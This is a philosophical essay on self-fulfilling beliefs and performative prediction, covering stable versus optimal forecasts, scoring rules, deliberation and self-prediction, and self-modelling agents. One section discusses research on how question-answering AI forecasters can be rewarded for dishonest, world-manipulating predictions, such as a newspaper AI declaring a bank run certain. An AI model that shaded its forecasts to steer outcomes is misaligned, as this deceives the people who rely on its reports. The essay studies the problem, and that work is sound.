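Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, the chance of heads after a certain signal is 0.6 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.625, which equals the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 0.667, although the chance of heads would then be only 0.633. By exaggerating, the forecaster lowers the expected inaccuracy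 from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

A common response to performative effects is to keep retraining the model on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth and curved loss functions, retraining converges on a unique stable model if the data are not too sensitive to the model. For a single credence scored by squared distance, the condition is that any change in credence moves the chance by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The pianist meets this condition with a fraction of 0.6, so each correction leaves her at 60 per cent of her previous distance from 0.5. For Alice in Promotion, the chance moves by exactly as much as her credence, so full corrections would keep her going back and forth like Dean.

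Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. The limit is small when predictions have little influence, but for the pianist it is 0.6, and the actual gap is 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin, even when the loss function is well behaved. Miller and colleagues compare such a model to an opinion that seems reasonable only inside an echo chamber.

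They also find where the trouble starts. If a credence of x makes the chance a + sx, the expected inaccuracy is

a + (s − 2a)x + (1 − 2s)x².

When s is below 1/2, the last term is positive and the graph is a bowl with a single lowest point, but above 1/2 it is a hill. Retraining still converges as long as s is below 1, so when s is between 1/2 and 1, as with the pianist's 0.6, it can lead steadily to the top of the hill. Miller and colleagues prove a general version, in which the threshold for a bowl-shaped loss is half the threshold for convergence. They recommend first estimating how the model affects the data and then minimising the loss directly.

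An agent often can't follow that advice, because she may not know what would have happened if she had believed something else. She needs to know less to achieve stability. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well, in hindsight, on the data one has induced, and optimality as "inherently a counterfactual statement". The pianist could find her fixed point by recording how often she passes at each level of confidence and adjusting her confidence accordingly, without working out why confidence helps her.

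Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events given a probability of 70 per cent occur. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of cases are also nearly stable under squared error. A good calibration record is therefore evidence that a forecaster is near a fixed point, but not that she is near the most accurate prediction she could have made.

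### Paying forecasters to be honest

Performative effects also weaken the case for using proper scoring rules to reward forecasters. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper on scoring rules that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan drops that assumption for events with two outcomes and shows that strictly proper rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

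Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study the problem more generally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They are interested in AI systems that only answer questions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals. They count a forecast as honest if it equals what the forecaster believes after making it, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points. They ask whether a forecaster trying to maximize their expected score will choose an honest forecast.

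In general she won't. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every credence strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a map whose only fixed point is that credence, but for which some other forecast has a better expected score. They start from the map in Leap, where every credence is a fixed point and the extreme ones score better than the middle. They then take a weighted average of that map and a constant equal to the chosen credence. If the constant's weight is small enough, an extreme forecast is no longer accurate but still scores better than the chosen credence. The pianist's formula has this form, since 0.2 + 0.6x is 60 per cent of Leap's map and 40 per cent of a constant 0.5.

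The constructed maps are not rare exceptions. With the Brier score, the slope of expected inaccuracy at a fixed point q is b′(q)(1 − 2q), where b′(q) is the rate at which the chance responds to the credence. Moving the credence slightly away from q adds only a tiny penalty for mismatch with the chance, because the penalty is the square of the mismatch, but it changes the chance in proportion to the move. A small step in one direction must therefore reduce expected inaccuracy, unless q is 1/2 or the chance doesn't respond to the credence at q. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for other smooth, strictly proper rules. If the map is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point short of certainty is zero.

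They also bound how far the forecast with the best expected score can be from the true probability. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap is at most half the maximum rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast. For example, if moving the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the true probability by at most 1 point, the best forecast is off by at most 5 points. In their simulations with two outcomes, where the true probability was a linear function of the forecast, this bound was tight for rates up to 0.5.

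They then generated 1,000 random linear maps for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 runs finished within the time limit. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.1 on average and above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are toy models, so the figures aren't estimates of how inaccurate real forecasters would be. But the forecaster's influence in them wasn't chosen to produce large errors, and errors of this size would matter in most uses of a forecast.

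Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are two outcomes and the client knows a limit on how strongly the chance responds to the forecast, some scoring rule makes the best forecast as close to honest as the client likes. However, any such rule must make the penalty for a given error vary enormously across the range of forecasts. It might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error below a certain level, which grows with the forecaster's influence.

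Another solution is to change the goal. If a training process keeps the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast, and only then recalculates them, it can settle only on fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result, that the price in a prediction market ends up near a fixed point if each trader is small. They prefer such methods because they give the forecaster no incentive to choose one fixed point over another.

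These results are about what forecasters announce, and not all of them carry over to belief. A forecaster can announce that an event is certain while privately giving it a chance of 0.8. The pianist can't do that with her own credence, because her credence is her private opinion. A forecaster who leaves a fixed point is being dishonest, while the pianist can leave one only if she deceives herself or doesn't know how her confidence affects her playing.

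### Choosing among several fixed points

Requiring honesty doesn't settle which forecast to make when several would be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, and the chance of a run matches the forecast at exactly three points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected inaccuracy, 0.09, although a forecast of 0.9 would probably ruin the bank. If the system may also make dishonest forecasts, it gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain. By their formula, the chance of a run would then be 0.946 and the expected inaccuracy only 0.054.

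Retraining isn't a good way to choose between fixed points either, because the result depends on the starting forecast. Any forecast above 0.6 leads to 0.9, and any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1. Under FixDT, an agent compares the fixed points by how good the results would be, so a newspaper that cared about depositors would publish 0.1. In Leap, Bob should be certain that he will clear the chasm, because that is the fixed point at which he gets across. This differs from wishful thinking because he considers only credences that would match his chance of success, so he remains calibrated.

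FixDT ranks each fixed point by the utility that someone holding that belief would expect, and Greaves's bank-balance objection to Arntzenius is a good test of that step. Someone who is certain that she has a million pounds in the bank expects a more comfortable life than someone who thinks she has a hundred. This is no reason to adopt the first belief, because adopting it wouldn't put any money in the account.

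FixDT gives the right answer about the bank balance itself. The balance doesn't depend on what she believes, so b gives the same output for every credence, and her evidence determines the only fixed point. FixDT also gives a sensible answer about Bob. If his map is correct, the utility he expects at each fixed point is what he would actually get, on average, by adopting it. Expectations calculated from different credences usually can't be compared, but these can, because they all rely on the same account of what his confidence would cause.

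The objection succeeds when a belief is only a sign of the facts. Suppose Dean learns that people's suspicions about their own arrogance are usually well founded. His credence that he is arrogant, conditional on his having credence q that he is, then equals q. This is the same map as Bob's, so every credence is a fixed point. Dean would rather not be arrogant, so under FixDT he should be certain that he isn't. But his credence has no effect on his character, and he would be adopting a flattering belief for the same bad reason as someone who believes he has a large bank balance because he wants one.

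Demski leaves open whether b should record only the effects of a belief. If it does, Dean avoids the bad advice in this example but also loses the good advice in Greaves's original case, where a map of effects alone would leave him at 0.3.

I think the best repair is to use two maps. An agent should test whether a credence is stable by considering everything that her having it would indicate, and choose between stable credences by considering only what each would cause. Bob's choice is unchanged, and the new version of Dean has no reason to favour the flattering credence. But the repair brings back Greaves's puzzle about where the weights come from. To work out what a credence would cause, an agent needs opinions about matters that her credence doesn't affect, and FixDT was meant to begin before she had settled on any.

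### Four views on five cases

The table gives all four views' verdicts on Greaves's cases. "Silent" means that a view has no answer without a further assumption. The learning view is silent wherever the agent has no new evidence to conditionalize on, and for Charlie and Emily it covers only what they have conclusive evidence for. The verdicts in Embezzlement assume that the colleague predicts perfectly. In Imps, ten children are in the summerhouse, and the consequence view scores only the eleven propositions about whether each child is outside.

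The entries for the fit view in Embezzlement and Arrogance rely on Konek and Levinstein's assumption that people know their own credences. If someone knows her credence and what it indicates about the facts, her present weights already reflect this. That is why the fit and fixed-point views agree so closely. They disagree in Leap, where all of Bob's options are equally rational on the fit view, but under FixDT he can choose by what he wants.

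| Case | Learning view | Consequence view | Fit view | Fixed-point view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion: confidence lowers Alice's chance | Silent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap: Bob's chance equals his credence | Silent | 0 or 1 | Any credence | Any credence is stable; FixDT picks 1 |
| Embezzlement: Charlie's colleague predicts her belief | Guilty; silent on the files | Evidential: innocent, if she has read more than four statements. Causal: guilty; files depend on her starting credence | Guilty; 1/2 in each statement | Guilty; 1/2 in each statement |
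| Arrogance: Dean's suspicion is a sign of humility | Silent | Evidential: 1/2. Causal: keep the present credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imps: children respond to Emily's belief | Visible child is there; silent on the others | Visible child isn't there; all the others will come out | Visible child is there; 1/2 in each of the others | Visible child is there; 1/2 in each of the others |

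## Whether an agent can predict its own choice while making it

Skyrms and Arntzenius ask a deliberating agent to treat her own leanings as evidence. She can do this only if she has credences about what she will choose, and some philosophers hold that she should have none until she has chosen. If they are right, the fixed-point view loses its procedure for reconsidering, and several calculations on the other views can't be completed because they require those credences.

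The pianist thinks that sending off recordings is a symptom of a hidden fault in technique. According to causal decision theory, she would be more accurate if she didn't send one to the second examiner. But that calculation weighted the outcomes by her credence of 0.6 in passing, which depends on her thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that she will send it. If she thought there was an even chance, and her credence in passing was still 0.3 if she sends it and 0.633 if she doesn't, her overall credence in passing would be 0.467. Her expected inaccuracy would then be 0.231 if she sent the recording and 0.277 if she didn't. Sending it has the lower expected inaccuracy once her credence that she will send it passes about 25 per cent. So a causal decision theorist can't tell her which act would leave her with more accurate beliefs until she has some idea which act she will choose.

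The evidential version uses only the two conditional credences, so it doesn't require the agent's credence about what she will choose. The fit view does require it, because it scores every belief by her present credence in passing. Reflection also requires it, because the average of her possible later credences depends on how likely she is to make the choices that lead to them.

### The case for having no such credence

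Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it makes no sense for someone to assign probabilities to the options she is currently choosing between, and Isaac Levi developed the argument under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among several options must treat each as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain that she will reject any particular one. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign a probability to choosing any particular option, although she can be certain that she will choose one of them.

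One argument for the strong thesis assumes that credences are fair betting rates, so a credence of 0.7 in rain means that you would pay up to 70p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. Suppose the pianist would rather send her recording than keep it, and someone offers her a bet that pays £1 if she sends it. She can buy the bet, post the recording and collect. Any price below £1 leaves her better off, so her betting rate is 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she will send the recording, and by the weak thesis keeping it is no longer an option for her. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice would then have no use, since its purpose is to narrow a set of options down to the best ones.

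Spohn's version concerns the odds. Suppose instead that the pianist would rather keep the recording, and that keeping it is worth 50p to her. If a bet costs 60p and pays £1.20 if she sends the recording, she would gain 60p by sending it, so she should take the bet and send it. A bet at the same odds that costs 6p and pays 12p would gain her only 6p, so she should refuse it. If the bets were on rain, someone who valued each penny equally would take both or neither, depending on how likely she thought rain was. When the bets are on her own act, her choice depends on whether the gain exceeds 50p, so the odds she accepts don't measure how likely she thinks the act is.

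Spohn and Levi also argue that such credences would be useless. The pianist decides by considering what would follow from each act and how much she would like it, without considering how likely she is to choose the act. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers someone who is wondering whether to get up and thinks that she will probably stay in bed. Her prediction is no reason to stay there. If she treats it as a reason to get up, she becomes more likely to get up, and the reason disappears.

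Levi claims that a deliberating agent's credences about its own choice can't determine expected values or the prices of bets, which is what people want credences for. He doesn't claim that an agent who has these credences is incoherent.

### Replies to the two arguments

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation need not exclude prediction. He says that if the offer of a bet would change how likely an event is, the price you would pay for the bet doesn't reveal the credence you had before the offer, but you may still have had one. He also points out that someone who doubts whether she would go through with the act might be wary of paying for the bet.

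Levi answers that in his set-up "buy the bet and send the recording" is a single option, which the pianist can choose. If she doubts that she would send it after paying, then sending it isn't fully under her control and she isn't deliberating about it in his sense. This protects the argument by narrowing what it covers. A pianist who buys the bet at breakfast and means to go to the post office after lunch can reasonably doubt that she will send the recording.

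Hájek gives the sharpest example against the betting argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Nobody would conclude that he had no credence about falling asleep before he heard of the bet. I think this defeats the betting argument, whatever one thinks about deliberation.

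Hájek also rejects Levi's claim that choice would become empty. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not have worked out which option is rational, so the others remain possible as far as she knows. Being certain that you won't do something also doesn't remove it from your options in the ordinary sense, since someone who is certain she won't order white wine is still able to order it.

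Hájek's positive argument is that banning these credences has odd effects elsewhere. Suppose that this morning you have a credence of 0.5 that you will drink red wine tonight. Under the ban, you would have to lose that credence when you opened the wine list and regain it when you ordered, even though you had learned nothing that could justify losing it. The ban would also rule out some credences about things other than your own choices. If Hájek is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq, then while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy he can have no credence that she will worry.

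If, while she deliberates, the pianist has no credence about whether she will send the recording, she could say only that her credence in passing the audition lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.633. Levi could accept this, and Hájek admits that anyone else who defends the ban on such credences could too. Once she has chosen, she can move to 0.3 or 0.633, provided that she can have a credence in passing conditional on sending the recording without having a credence that she will send it. Hájek thinks this is possible. But until she chooses, she has no single credence in passing for a scoring rule to score.

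### How much of the dispute is about words

James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that an agent must have credences about her own acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out his model. As the pianist deliberates, her confidence that she will decide to send the recording rises when sending looks better and falls when it looks worse. Joyce argues that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so a stronger belief brings more evidence in its favour and isn't wishful thinking. When she becomes certain, she has decided. Joyce agrees with Spohn that these credences don't help to justify an act, but he thinks they help to explain how deliberation causes it.

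Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about what to call a belief. They start from Frank Ramsey's account, on which a credence is a disposition to accept some gambles and reject others. They compare the gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can set however she likes, and the pattern she sets reveals her credences about everything else. A further gamble on how she sets one of the switches just adds a reward for setting it that way. In this model Levi's thesis is true, because nothing the agent does could reveal a credence about her own current choice.

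We can easily build a model in which the thesis that an agent can't have credences about its current choice is false. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone assistant uses his past behaviour to assign probabilities to what he will do. If we count the man and his phone as one agent, that agent has credences about its current choice. Joyce gets a similar result by counting a growing intention as a kind of belief, whereas Ramsey would have kept the two separate.

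Liu and Price find that both sides accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, the principle that a free agent who is deliberating may ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do. They trace this to what Richard Moran and others call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are about to do, you consider what there is reason to do. Liu and Price go further than Joyce and say that an agent who starts deliberating has stopped treating what she will do as a question about evidence, so she can't take that evidence into account.

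This seems right about how people answer the question "What shall I do?", but too strong as a claim about what they can know. Suppose the phone's forecasts have been right nine times out of ten about whether the pianist posts things she has promised to post, and she can read its latest forecast while she is still deciding. The forecast gives her no reason to post the recording, but it is good evidence about whether she will, and ignoring it would make her own forecast worse. It is also evidence about whether she has the hidden fault, and therefore about whether she will pass.

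### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, which he published in 2007, makes this indirect influence as large as possible. Suppose this time that pressing the button that kills all psychopaths is worth 1 to the man if he isn't a psychopath and −4 if he is, with not pressing still worth 0. As before, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.1 if he doesn't, or 0.1 + 0.8a overall if a is his credence that he will press. The causal value of pressing is then

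1 − 5(0.1 + 0.8a) = 0.5 − 4a.

| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | Causal value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −3.5 |

Pressing looks good when his credence that he will press is below 1/8 and bad when it is above. Under causal decision theory, he should press if he is sure that he won't, and he shouldn't if he is sure that he will. Without any credence about pressing, he could only place its value between −3.5 and 0.5, so he couldn't use the theory to decide. Hájek points out that, in general, causal decision theory needs credences about options whenever the agent's choice is a sign of something that matters to the outcome. Joyce therefore concedes too much when he says that these credences play no part in evaluating acts. The number a doesn't appear in the standard formula for the value of pressing,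 but it affects that value through the man's opinion of himself.

Evidential decision theory uses the credence of 0.9 conditional on pressing, so it values pressing at −3.5 and recommends not pressing, whatever the man expects to do. Levi's preferred theory recommends the same, since it too uses probabilities conditional on each option. But the man needs a basis for the 0.9. Suppose he knows that 90 per cent of psychopaths would press and 10 per cent of other people would. To work out how likely he is to be a psychopath if he presses, he needs a prior credence that he is one. If that is 0.5, the answer is 0.9, but the same figures imply a credence of 0.5 that he will press. Levi notices this in Newcomb's problem and concludes that such predicaments aren't proper decision problems. That conclusion is hard to accept, because a person could easily have evidence of this kind and still have to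 choose.

In deliberational dynamics, the man keeps updating on his own leanings until he settles at a credence of 1/8 that he will press the button. Pressing and not pressing then look equally good to him, but he still has to choose. At this point his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.2, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.16. Once he knows his choice, that credence will be 0.9 if he pressed and 0.1 if he didn't, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.09 either way. He can therefore expect choosing to make him more accurate about whether he is a psychopath, even though he can't predict what he will choose.

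### Planning around one's own later choices

Levi's and Spohn's arguments apply only to the choice an agent is making now. Earlier, the pianist allowed for a 20 per cent chance that she would misread the examiner's letter. She was using this prediction about her later behaviour to decide something else, so neither argument applies to it.

This distinction is less clear for difficult actions, because someone has to decide on them now and keep choosing them later. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, complains that Hájek's examples are too easy, since anyone who chooses red wine can simply drink it. She borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić. A woman is deciding whether to run a marathon, which will take months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. It seems irrational for her to believe she will keep this one, and insincere to resolve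 to do something she expects not to do. Yet people make such resolutions all the time, and Vavova thinks they would live much poorer lives if they didn't.

In a second version she is sure to keep up the training, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both versions. Vavova thinks the runner should regard the two figures differently, since only the training is up to her. Vavova concludes that deliberation makes prediction more complicated but still possible. The runner still needs the statistics. Similarly, a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit will probably try without support and fail too.

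Vavova sketches two ways this might work. The first is that the runner may be more confident of success than the known chance warrants. Judged by accuracy, this is a mistake. If her chance of keeping up the training is 0.3 whatever she believes, a credence of 0.5 adds 0.04 to her expected inaccuracy. The second, which is more promising, is that her track record is weaker evidence about training than the lottery odds are about winning. Her old resolutions may have been half-hearted, and she may be able to tell that this one isn't. If confidence would itself help her to train, her case is like that of the earlier pianist who plays better when she expects to do well. Her 30 per cent record then reflects how often she succeeds at her usual level of confidence, not how often she would at a higher one.

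Marušić thinks that predicting your own free choices is a way of evading them, because you treat a matter that is up to you as though it weren't. White replies that you can expect to break a resolution while fully accepting that you would be the one who broke it. In his example, you are thinking of ringing your mother on Mother's Day. It would be best to ring and be kind, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. If a kind call is worth 10, emailing instead is worth 4 and a cruel call is worth −10, you should ring only if the chance that you will be kind is above 70 per cent.

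People can also use such expected-value calculations to excuse too much. In another of White's examples, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret, expecting him to keep it. Pierre knows he is bad at keeping secrets and will betray her sooner or later, so he decides to tell the story now, when it will make him popular. His choice has the higher expected value, since a betrayal with some benefit is better than one with none. White thinks Pierre is exploiting his own weakness, whereas you are trying to limit the damage from yours.

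White proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint" to separate the two cases. Someone who expects to fall short of the best course may choose the second best, but only for reasons that don't conflict with the best course. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to send an email, and it is also a reason to ring and be kind. Popularity is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret, but the reasons for keeping it already outweighed popularity, and the prediction that he will fail to keep it doesn't change that.

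The constraint allows an agent to predict her own choice but limits what she can use that prediction to justify. Pierre's forecast of his own disloyalty, for example, may be accurate. The same distinction applies to agents who are trying to manage their own beliefs. If the pianist expects to misread the examiner's letter, she can ask a friend to read it for her, because her aim is to form an accurate opinion. But she shouldn't use the same expectation to justify throwing the letter away unopened to avoid an unpleasant morning.

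White is less sure about a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full packet so that she will save ten dollars if she fails. Her thrift doesn't conflict with quitting for good, so the constraint permits it, but keeping the packet makes failure more likely. An expected-value calculation can already count that against keeping it. White is inclined to add that she should give the cost of failing less weight than the plan that gives her the best hope of success.

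### Agents that model their own actions

Researchers who design formal agents have to decide whether the agent's model of the world includes the agent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, include it. Their agent takes an action, receives an observation and repeats, and a hidden state s that it can't see may influence both. Its model μ gives each history a probability by multiplying three kinds of factor:

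μ(s) × the product over steps i of μ(aᵢ | s, past) × μ(eᵢ | s, past, aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action at step i and eᵢ the observation that follows. The middle factor is the agent's model of itself, because it gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each hidden state.

Everitt and colleagues require the self-model to give every action a probability above zero after any history the model allows. If the model ruled an action out, the agent couldn't condition on taking it, and so couldn't consider it. This requirement resembles Levi's weak thesis, but the agent also assigns definite probabilities to its own actions, which his strong thesis forbids. The agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the self-model gives some probability to actions that the agent will certainly not take.

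The button example shows this mismatch. Suppose an agent's self-model assigns a probability of 0.05 to pressing, and therefore 0.14 to the hidden state of being a psychopath. The causal value of pressing is then 0.3, so the agent presses, although its model assigned a 95 per cent chance to not pressing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the model will differ from reality, and assume only that it is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent. In this example the self-prediction matters, because a more accurate one would have changed the choice.

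An evidential agent facing a series of choices must also decide whether to condition on its next action alone or on its whole plan. Suppose the man with the button plans to wait a day and then press it. Conditioning only on today's waiting tells him nothing today about whether he is a psychopath, but if he conditions on the whole plan, he already has strong evidence that he is. Everitt and colleagues define both versions of evidential decision theory, which agree when only one choice remains. They find that causal decision theory has just one natural extension to a series of choices.

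In later work, the agent learns its self-model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces this search with a prediction of what it will do. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies, gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will afterwards behave as the mixture predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

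To value a present action, Self-AIXI needs to forecast its later actions, but it doesn't need the probability that it will take the present one. That forecast may still be poor. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes that the agent should occasionally act at random, which would allow a proof of near-optimality without those assumptions.

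In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have the agent predict its observations and its own actions with one joint model. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so its own actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe. If two copies of the agent play a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions, including those about itself, converge on the truth.

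This gives self-predictions a use that Spohn and Levi didn't consider. An agent that assigned its actions no probabilities in advance couldn't later favour the hypotheses that had predicted them best. So even if these probabilities don't help the agent with its present choice, they help it learn what sort of agent it is, and any forecast of its later beliefs depends on that.

### What would settle the question

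One test is whether two agents who differ only in how likely they think they are to choose each option, and in what follows from that, should ever choose differently. Causal decision theorists have to say yes because of cases like the button, while evidential decision theorists say no. So we can't settle whether these credences are useless in choice separately from the dispute between the two theories.

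Researchers could test how well these credences forecast people's choices. They could ask people who are still deciding, with no money at stake, how likely they are to choose each option. They could then compare their Brier scores with those of an observer who knows only their past behaviour. If the deliberators did better, they would have information worth using, whether we call it a belief or a half-formed intention.

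The pianist doesn't always need to settle whether she can predict her own choice. With the first examiner, sending the recording gives her a lower expected inaccuracy however likely she thinks she is to send it. If she is sure that she won't send it, her expected inaccuracy is 0.204 for sending and 0.232 for not sending. If she is sure that she will, the figures are 0.143 and 0.321. With the second examiner, whether sending it would make her more accurate depends on how likely she thinks she is to send it.

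## Statements about one's own beliefs that no belief can match

For some statements about oneself, no credence is accurate. The pianist's choice about the second examiner is different, because some credence about it would have been accurate whatever she decided. Suppose she writes sentence G on a card: "My credence in this sentence is below 1/2". If her credence in G is 0.3, G is true and she should be certain of it. If her credence is 0.8, or exactly 1/2, G is false and she should reject it. The belief map for G is the same as Alice's in the extreme version of Promotion. It drops from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and has no fixed point.

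Alice's boss could misread her, though, whereas nothing stands between the pianist's credence and the truth of G.

She can still predict how accurate each credence would be. Her inaccuracy is (1 − q)² if her credence q is below 1/2 and q² otherwise, so its minimum is 0.25, at exactly q = 1/2. But if she acts on this forecast and adopts that credence, she will have a credence of 1/2 in a sentence that she can see is false.

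### An argument for incoherence

Coherent credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. In 2013 Michael Caie argued that cases like this one can make it rational to break that rule. The truth of G depends only on her credence in G, so she can choose her credence in not-G separately. If her credence in G is 1/2, not-G is true, so her most accurate credence in not-G is 1.

| Credence in G | Credence in not-G | Truth of G | Total inaccuracy |
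|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |

The first row is the best that any coherent pair can do, and the incoherent pair in the second row halves its inaccuracy.

This seems to contradict James Joyce's 1998 theorem that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth however the world turns out. For the pair (0.5, 1), one such alternative is (0.25, 0.75). Its inaccuracy is 0.125 rather than 0.25 if G is false, and 1.125 rather than 1.25 if G is true. But if she adopted the alternative, G would be true, and her inaccuracy would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Carr concludes that Joyce's theorem compares credences as lists of numbers, not as states that someone might be in.

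The argument also works without a self-referential sentence. In Carr's version, a reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence in success is at most 1/2. Your credences are then most accurate if you assign 1/2 to success and 0 to failure.

According to Carr, Joyce replies that adopting the incoherent pair can be a good act that leaves you in a bad state. He compares it to swallowing a pill that would make you take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist should swallow the pill if the predictor will notice, but should still call the later choice irrational. Carr finds this plausible for self-defeating beliefs, where she thinks neither option is attractive. The coherent credences are unstable, because anyone who notices they have them has a reason to change them.

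But the incoherent pair is also unstable. Not-G is the claim that the pianist's credence in G is at least 1/2. In the second row of the table, she is certain of this, which implies that G is false, yet her credence in G stays at 1/2. If she drew the obvious conclusion, her credence in G would fall to 0 and G would become true. Her extra accuracy comes from knowing her own credence in G without using that knowledge to revise it.

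Bets also seem to favour incoherence. Suppose she treats her credences as fair prices for bets that pay £1. With credence 1/2 in both G and not-G, she would buy a bet on G for 50p and sell a bet on not-G for 50p. She would lose both bets and £1 in total. With the incoherent pair she would lose only 50p, because she would charge £1 for the bet on not-G. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that an agent should not bet with his credences in this case. That seems right, because someone who knows that her credence in G is 1/2 also knows that a bet on G will lose, and so has no reason to pay for it. But this doesn't answer the accuracy argument, since the figures in the table don't depend on what she would pay for anything.

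### When expected accuracy is undefined

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie has since found a wider problem for the consequence view, which he calls credal consequentialism. G is one of the few cases the problem doesn't affect. On the causal version of the view, the expected accuracy of a credence depends on what would be true if the agent adopted it. Caie imagines someone whose only opinions are about whether it is raining. Even if it is raining, that doesn't settle whether it still would be if she adopted a credence of 0.7, because in a few strange possible worlds the weather responds to what she believes. Her credence in rain therefore doesn't determine how accurate she should expect a credence of 0.7 to be, and the same is true of infinitely many other credences.

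Caie argues that there is no principled way to pick out the good options when infinitely many have no expected value. The consequence view must then permit every credence about the rain, forbid every credence, or not apply to any of them.

She could try to form opinions about how the weather depends on her beliefs. But each new opinion adds to the belief states she might adopt, and the number of ways accuracy might depend on her choice grows even faster. If each of n belief states could have either of two levels of accuracy, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Caie concludes that, outside some unusual cases, she can compare her options only if she rules out infinitely many of these possibilities. G is an unusual case because whatever credence she has in G settles whether it is true. The consequence view therefore gives a definite answer about G, that she should be incoherent, but it may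 give no answer about rain.

Most people rule out that their beliefs affect the weather, and they are surely entitled to. This makes Caie's result less damaging than it first looks, but the consequence view can't explain why they may rule this out. A person's certainty that her beliefs don't affect the weather is itself a belief, and she needs it before she can work out the expected accuracy of any belief. The pianist's forecasts have the same gap, because her calculations took it as given that her chance of passing was 0.2 + 0.6x. The fit view avoids the problem because it scores a credence in each possible world without considering what would be true if someone adopted it.

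### Learning that one is usually wrong

Ordinary evidence can have a structure like G's. Suppose a teacher shows the pianist ten years of competition results in which the judges marked her down whenever she was confident she had played well and praised her whenever she was confident she had played badly. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. They hold that the two discoveries call for extremely different responses.

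If the pianist's first impressions had no connection with the marks, she should give them little weight. If they were usually the opposite of the truth, she could reverse them and take a good feeling as a sign of a bad performance. But suppose the results concern her settled opinions, the ones she holds after making every correction she can think of. Reversing one of these would give her another settled opinion, and the same evidence would count against it.

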